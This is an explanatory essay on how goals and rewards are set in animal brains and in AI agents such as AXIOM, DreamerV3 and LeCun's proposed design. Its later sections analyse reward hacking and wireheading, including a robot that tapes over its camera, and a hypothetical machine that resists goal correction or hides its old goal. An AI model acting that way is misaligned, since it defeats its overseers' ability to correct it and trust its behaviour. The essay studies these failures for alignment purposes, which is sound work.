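Some dopamine signals seem unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port after mostly low tones and to another after mostly high ones. They recorded dopamine in the back of the striatum, called the tail, and in the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows reward.

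They propose that dopamine in the tail signals an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the animal's own action was. In a simple version,

action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

If a mouse goes left after a low tone half the time, the error when it goes left is 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. Whether going left earns water doesn't directly affect the error.

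The recordings fitted this account. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum accompanied movements towards the opposite side of the body and shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than the mice expected. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine signal was much more like a reward prediction error.

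Triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice were choosing a port made them more likely, over the session, to repeat that choice after the same sounds. The stimulation didn't make them prefer the place where they received it, which suggests that it strengthened a habit without feeling good.

In a computer model, habits alone could not solve the task. A learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random because it repeated its earlier random choices. A learner with reward prediction errors solved the task, and one with both kinds of error learned faster. The mice also seemed to learn from reward first and form habits later. Shutting down cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and it consistently affected choices only once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

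Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the region also responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the action error. So the action error may be free of value even though the threat signal is not.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. The rats first learned that one neutral cue predicted another, and only later learned about reward. This fits theories in which the brain learns a map of the world before it has any use for the map, including active inference and Hawkins's theory. But dopamine can't be essential to all such learning,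 since mice that cannot make dopamine still learned where food was.

In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward first establishes which action to take, and action prediction errors then preserve it, so these results don't show that an animal can acquire preferences without an innate source. They do matter for how easily engineers could change a machine's behaviour. If engineers copied the system that learns from action prediction errors, a new reward function would not directly alter the stored habits. In monkeys, similar associations between sights and actions last more than 100 days without reward.

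### Hypothalamic circuits for particular wants

The salt experiment implies that some evaluation is innate but doesn't identify the cells that provide it. Studies of social need come closer to doing so. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, reports two groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone, and it promotes the search for company. The other was active when the mouse rejoined its companions, and it helps to end that search. Hunger and fullness are similarly controlled by separate signals.

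The mice needed touch to satisfy this want. Seeing, hearing and smelling other mice was not enough. Some inbred strains also reacted much more strongly to isolation than others, which suggests that genes influence how strong the want is.

In Zhao, Chae and colleagues' *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025), the effects depended on sex and context. Silencing a group of preoptic neurons in female mice that had lived alone for three days made them investigate and mount other females less. Silencing the same neurons in isolated males did not reduce social behaviour, so there is probably no single switch for sociability. Asterisk also describes work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on hypothalamic neurons that control mating by combining an animal's internal drive with social contact. As with salt, the response depends on both the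 body's state and something in the outside world.

Byrnes's theory predicts specialised innate circuits like these, as does the version of active inference that puts set points in the hypothalamus. In that version, the activity of the isolation neurons could represent a mismatch between expected and actual company. Hawkins would attribute the need for company to the older brain. The findings fit less well with a theory in which social preferences come entirely from habit, which would need another explanation for the dedicated pair of cell groups and the difference between strains.

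These circuits don't rule out a role for experience. Laboratory mice usually grow up in groups, so a mouse that simply preferred what it was used to would also miss company. A stronger test would compare the cells' development and effects in mice with very different early social lives. The circuits also don't show that all evaluation comes from the hypothalamus, or that their output always acts as a reward rather than just as a command to behave in a certain way.

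### Neurons that learned Pong

DishBrain is the most striking apparent example of goal-directed learning without a reward system. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) describes how Brett Kagan and colleagues grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on an electrode array and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, and no hypothalamus, brainstem or body.

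1. Electrodes in one region stimulated the neurons in patterns that indicated where the ball was.
2. A computer read the activity of other regions and moved the paddle accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, predictable signal.
4. If it missed, they received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation, after which the game restarted.

The cultures showed signs of learning within five minutes, but the control conditions did not. The improvement was modest, as the cultures kept missing and a few hits in a row counted as a long rally. To learn over time, they needed feedback as well as information about the ball.

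Active inference predicted the improvement. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should come to favour activity that leads to hits. Leventov argues in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that the experiment is hard to make sense of in any other way.

A reinforcement learning theorist could also explain the cultures' improvement by treating the predictable signal as a reward and the unpredictable one as a punishment. Or the cultures might improve without predicting anything, if the longer stimulation after a miss disrupted the pattern of connections that had produced it, while a hit left the successful pattern in place. The two kinds of feedback differed in duration as well as predictability, so a better test would give the same amount of stimulation after hits and misses and vary only how predictable it was.

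In a 2023 reply, Fuat Balci and other neuroscientists also objected to the title's claim of sentience, arguing that the results did not justify describing the cultures as sentient or intelligent. Their dispute is more about what to call the behaviour than about whether the paddle control improved.

DishBrain supports the claim that neural tissue can change its behaviour in a useful direction without dopamine neurons or a steering subsystem. The preference for predictable input may belong to the neurons, but the experimenters turned it into a preference for hitting the ball by choosing which regions would sense the ball and move the paddle, what counted as a miss, and what feedback followed a miss. If active inference explains the learning, swapping the feedback for hits and misses should teach a culture to miss.

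## What engineers specify when they build these systems

In DishBrain, the experimenters decided what the neurons would learn by choosing the feedback for hits and misses. Engineers who write software based on these theories also have to choose the feedback, and even supporters of active inference often use a reward. The clearest case is AXIOM, a game-playing agent (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025).

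### An active inference agent that receives a reward

AXIOM plays ten simple video games. In Explode it moves a bucket to catch falling bombs, and in Cross it tries to cross an eight-lane road. Each game gives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. AXIOM uses four linked models to learn from the pixels on the screen, one frame at a time.

1. The first groups pixels into objects and records each object's position, speed, colour and shape.
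2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third builds a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing.
4. The fourth predicts which motion an object will follow next and what reward will come, given the object's type and position, what is near it and what the player does.

Each model adds a category when none of its existing ones fits. Every 500 frames, the program tries to merge similar categories in the fourth model. For example, after missing the ball in several places, it can learn one general rule that it loses a point when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

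To choose an action, AXIOM imagines 512 plans of 32 steps each and scores them:

score = sum over future steps t of 0.99ᵗ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain)

A point ten steps away counts as 0.90 of a point now, and a nat of information counts as 0.1 of a point. Predicted reward takes the place of a separate table of prior preferences. The 0.1 weight is also a curiosity setting of the kind that Sajid and colleagues said active inference could do without.

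Like AXIOM, several active inference programs have reused reward functions from reinforcement learning tasks, according to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022). One method treats the reward as an observation and sets its highest value as the preferred observation.

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with the reinforcement learners DreamerV3, which learns a world model, and BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which does not. The table shows the total reward after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are for versions of AXIOM, each with one part removed.

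| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
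| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games and tied with the better one in two. In the other two, Cross and Drive, it lost to both, although the paper's summary describes it as at least on par in every game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 had 420 million.

The comparison favours AXIOM in some ways. AXIOM's developers also designed the games, whose single-coloured objects suit a program with built-in knowledge of objects, and the programs played for few steps. When given 100,000 steps, BBF did about as well at Hunt as AXIOM had in 10,000, though DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress.

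Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely and has to apply what it learns in one place to another. Without merging, the score in Gold fell from 190 to 45. Removing information gain raised the average score in eight games, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Early collisions are informative, so a curious agent repeats them and loses points. Heins and colleagues expect curiosity to help more in games where rewards are harder to find.

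The programmers also changed the objects' colours or shapes halfway through training, but not the rewards. If they had changed the rewards, AXIOM would have had to relearn its reward predictions but could have kept what it had learned about objects and motions. The two aren't fully separate, because the program merges categories partly by whether they predict the same reward. If it had merged all its experiences of collecting coins into one category, and the programmers then made coins on the left of the screen subtract a point, it would have to split that category as well as change a predicted reward.

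A designer can build reward into a machine even if the theory behind it doesn't include reward. AXIOM's reward comes from the code of the games, which Heins and colleagues produced with help from a language model. A robot in a kitchen has no built-in score, so its engineers would have to write one or give it a goal another way.

### Dreamer and a cost that cannot learn

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, which uses reward in three learned parts: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model learns to predict what will happen, including the reward. The critic and the actor then learn from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates.

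DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Its programmers rewarded intermediate steps as well as the diamond. They gave a point for each of 12 milestones, such as the first log, the first furnace and the first iron pickaxe, and made small adjustments for losing or regaining health.

If engineers wanted the agent to collect something else, the reward predictor would have to learn the new rule first. The critic and actor would then need more imagined practice, so old values would persist for a while, as in any actor-critic learner. Most of the world model could stay the same, because Hafner and colleagues found that it learns mainly by reconstructing what it observes and much less by predicting reward. AXIOM has no critic or actor to retrain, so its plans would change as soon as its reward predictions did.

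The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar division of labour explicit in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed machine chooses actions that it predicts will keep its cost low:

cost = intrinsic cost + the critic's forecast of later intrinsic cost

In LeCun's design, engineers write the intrinsic cost, which covers basic drives such as avoiding damage. He keeps it fixed during learning to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. The critic learns to predict this cost, so it would have to relearn if the engineers replaced it. This resembles Byrnes's division between steering and learning subsystems, although LeCun usually speaks of cost where Byrnes speaks of reward.

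A fixed cost formula gives limited protection if another part of the system can change its weights. In LeCun's design, a module called the configurator adjusts the weight of each part of the cost so that the machine can concentrate on one task at a time. If hitting a person has a cost of 100 and the configurator sets the weight of that cost to 0, the 100 remains in the formula but no longer affects any plan. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn, so engineers would have to decide which weights it could never lower.

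LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. Published work on his design has concentrated on the world model, and the intrinsic cost remains much less developed. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned to predict video, and then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings how a robot arm's movements change a scene. To have the arm move an object, a user gives the model a picture of the desired result, and the model picks the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture in its internal representation. V-JEPA 2 has no intrinsic cost or critic, but it depends on the user to supply its goal.

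### Goals without a coded reward

Monty, the program based on cortical columns, likewise has no reward. Its goals currently come from rules its developers wrote for moving its sensors, and engineers could replace those rules without retraining its object models. That may change once Monty can turn practised plans into habits, which *The Thousand Brains Project* leaves to future versions.

Language models are a more important contrast, because they are the most capable AI systems in use and nobody wrote their values as a formula. They first learn to predict text. Developers then write principles for how the model should behave and use them in further training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one method. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and learns from the rewrites. It then judges which of two answers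 follows the principles better. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, whose scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

The developers specify a good deal here, but they do it in sentences such as "be honest", which rely on the concept of honesty the AI has already learned from human text. The reward comes from a trained model, and the preferences this reward produces end up in the same weights as the AI's knowledge. If the developers revise a principle, they have to retrain the AI's behaviour.

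AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) discusses a paper that treats large language models as active inference agents, atypical mainly because they lack a tight loop between acting and seeing the results. Language models that run code and read its output now have part of that loop, so they are closer to typical active inference agents.

| System | Where the goal sits | Who supplies it | What must be relearned if it changes |
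|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | The game's score, with learned predictions of it in the world model | The game's programmers | The reward predictions |
| Dreamer | The environment's score, with learned effects in the reward predictor, critic and actor | The environment's programmers | The reward predictor, then the critic and actor |
| LeCun's proposal | A fixed intrinsic cost | The designers | The critic and any learned habits |
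| V-JEPA 2's robot arm | A picture of the result | The user | Nothing |
| Monty | Rules for moving the sensors and stopping | The developers | Nothing in the present version |
| Leading language models | The network's weights | Developers, through principles and training, and the people who wrote the text | The model's behaviour, through further training |

### Goals that misstate what the designers meant

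The designers of Cross wanted a player that could get across the road. After 10,000 steps, the version of AXIOM without curiosity had the best average score, though it stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions. A skilled player would have scored higher, but under this reward, giving up earned a higher score than trying and failing. A designer who looked only at the scores would have picked the agent that never crossed.

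Writing the goal as a prior preference wouldn't avoid this, because converting a reward into a preference keeps the outcomes in the same order. In LeCun's design, the machine could not unlearn a mistake in the intrinsic cost, so the mistake would persist until the designers replaced that cost. A written principle is more flexible but can still be ambiguous. "Keep the user safe" might lead one model to warn a climber about the weather and another to refuse to help plan the climb.

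Active inference may make some mistakes easier to trace. Friston and colleagues argued in April 2026 that when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause lies in its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model, rather than in how it makes decisions. If a robot leaves dirty plates in the sink, an engineer can check whether it believes the plates are clean or has no preference for clean ones. AXIOM allows this kind of inspection. Heins and colleagues mapped where it expected to gain and lose points, and one map showed a patch of expected loss below the paddle.

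But an engineer can read a system's preference correctly and still not notice that it is the wrong one. AXIOM's maps show what it predicts will be rewarded, which helps only if someone also checks whether the rewards are right.

### Goals that a machine can meet by altering its sensors

The easiest way for an agent to satisfy preferences over its observations may be to interfere with its sensors.

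Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a preference of 0.881 to an image of a clean floor and 0.119 to an image of a dirty floor. Mopping produces the clean image 80% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.527. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera produces the clean image every time, with a penalty of 0.127, so without curiosity the robot would use the tape.

Curiosity gives some protection, because a covered camera reveals nothing new. The robot would mop if mopping yielded more than 0.4 nats of information. But the protection weakens as the preference grows stronger. Doubling the utilities behind the preference changes the costs to 0.818 for mopping and 0.018 for covering the camera, so mopping would have to yield more than 0.8 nats.

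A better solution is to put the preference on the state of the floor. If the robot knows that tape doesn't clean anything, it will predict that the floor will still be dirty after it tapes the camera, which carries a penalty of 2.127, and it will choose to mop. This works only if its world model includes what the tape does. A robot that had never learned the difference between a floor and a photograph could still choose to tape the camera.

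Reward signals have the same weakness. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as tampering with how reward is measured, whereas other kinds of reward hacking exploit loopholes in the rule. The name comes from the experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains. AXIOM and DreamerV3 can't reach the code that counts their points, but a robot whose owner rewards it with a button might learn to press the button. The paper concludes that preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it.

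Byrnes points out that if an AI's reward comes from human judgement, people can punish it for lying only when they catch it, which may teach it to lie more skilfully. He would prefer a reward that depends on what the AI is thinking, but engineers would then need to know which of its thoughts are dishonest.

### Goals that depend on learned concepts

To reward a machine for honesty or give it a preference for a clean floor, engineers have to find the machine's concept of honesty or cleanliness. This was easy for colour in AXIOM, because its designers described each object with ten numbers and used three of them for colour. When they changed the colours in some tests, they could tell the program to ignore those three numbers and recognise objects by shape. This prevented the usual drop in performance in the game Explode, but it didn't help in Fruits, where fruits and rocks have the same shape.

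The designers could find where AXIOM represented colour because they had built that representation in. AXIOM learned its object types, and these were less stable. When the colours changed in Explode, the program created new types for the player and the bomb, and assigned the bomber to the type it had previously used for the player. If engineers had programmed it to protect anything of the "player" type, it would have begun protecting the bomber. The meaning of a preference can therefore change even if the number that represents it doesn't.

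LeCun's intrinsic cost would have this problem too, because it is fixed code that takes the machine's learned description of the world as input. If learning changed how that description represented people, a cost for harming them could stop applying.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests using the machine's own concepts to set what it values. Engineers would prompt a partly trained system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active units to the critic, the part that estimates value. The critic would then assign the concept a high value, and its estimates would guide the system's plans and train its habits.

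This avoids having to define flourishing in code. But representations of other things, such as the engineer's voice or pictures of smiling people, might be active at the same moment, and the same button would make the critic assign value to those too. Repeating the process with different wording and speakers might separate the concept from these other things, though the engineers would still need a way to check that it had.

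In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes keeping beliefs and preferences in ordinary language so that people can read and oversee them directly. The design combines language models with active inference and passes preferences and safety constraints through a hierarchy of agents. This would make a wrong preference easier to spot, provided the sentences actually control what the agents do. If a network interprets the sentences, engineers also have to know what meaning it assigns to the words.

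Readable models have so far worked mainly on a small scale. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) cites AXIOM as evidence that such models can compete with neural networks. It describes learning the structure of much larger models as an unsolved problem and lists safety demonstrations as future work.

### Values that outlast a correction

After engineers correct a machine's goal, it still partly pursues the old one until its learned values adjust to the new one. A system that can plan far ahead might also try to stop the correction.

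Suppose a machine values each solar panel it builds at 1. It expects to build 100 more, but its engineers plan to give it a different goal after the next five. By its present values, accepting the change is worth 5, while blocking it is worth 90 if that means building ten fewer panels. The machine would therefore prefer to block the change even without a drive for self-preservation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives this kind of incentive as the reason corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction or shutdown by authorised people, is hard to guarantee.

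*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separating safety goals from the reward for performance and giving them priority. In the example, accepting a correction might be worth 1,000, far more than the 100 panels the machine expects to build. The paper proves limits on how often such an agent would violate its safety goals, even if it learned them with small errors and plans imperfectly. This is a strong case for writing some goals by hand, but engineers still have to define what counts as accepting a correction. A machine that formally accepted a correction while hiding a copy of its old goal might satisfy a careless definition.

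Byrnes also expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its working life, including after a correction, with no firm line between training and use. A machine that tries to be helpful today could acquire new ideas and no longer be trying six months later, so one successful test would not show that it will keep trying.

Agents that learn preferences by counting can be especially hard to correct through experience, because they tend to avoid the outcomes that would change their counts. Engineers would have to reset the counts directly.

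Adam Safron and colleagues see an advantage in stable learned values. In *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), they propose that active inference agents could develop "value cores", relatively stable states that the agents keep returning to in their plans and actions. Repeatedly choosing actions and learning preferences would reinforce these states, somewhat as habits shape a personality. With suitable training, the agents would keep seeking goals that fit both their own values and shared ones.

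A value core might protect good values from bad influences, but the same stability would make bad values hard to correct. The core's values would depend on the agent's early preferences and experience, so engineers would have to get those right before the core became stable.

Safron and colleagues also hope to avoid highly intelligent machines with values incompatible with people's, because intelligence and values are "entangled (rather than orthogonal)" in these agents. This is doubtful for active inference in general, since an engineer could reverse the animal's preferences in the food example without changing what it knew. Entanglement may occur in agents that learn their preferences and world model together, but it doesn't guarantee good values. The mountain car's goal and knowledge shared the same numbers, and its designers could still have sent it anywhere.

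### Agents that model other people's interests

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues instead propose an "empathetic" agent that learns how other agents see the world, including what they believe and want. It could then infer whether they were well or suffering. Because it seeks information, it would also be curious about them, and the researchers expect it to be cautious with them.

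Such an agent might avoid harming someone by accident, but a confidence trickster also needs to know what other people want. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) therefore separates understanding from concern. It gives each plan a social score:

G(social) = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

G(self) is the plan's expected free energy for the agent, and G(other) is the agent's estimate of the same quantity for someone else. As before, lower scores are better. The number λ sets how much the other's interests count.

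Suppose two robots need the same charging point, and lower scores are better. If the first robot takes the charger immediately, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. If it waits, each scores 2. The first robot weights the other's score by λ and its own by 1 − λ. With λ = 0, it takes the charger, because 1 is lower than 2. With λ = 0.5, taking the charger scores 2.5 and waiting scores 2, so it waits. It switches at λ = 1/3, though it understands the other robot equally well in both cases.

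The paper warns against valuing others equally in all circumstances, because partners behave differently and the agent has its own needs. It recommends mechanisms that preserve concern for others but adjust it to the situation. Engineers would have to supply λ and these mechanisms, or at least the rule by which the agent learns the mechanisms. They would also have to specify whose interests G(other) covers, because a robot that gave full weight to other robots and none to people would also fit the formula.
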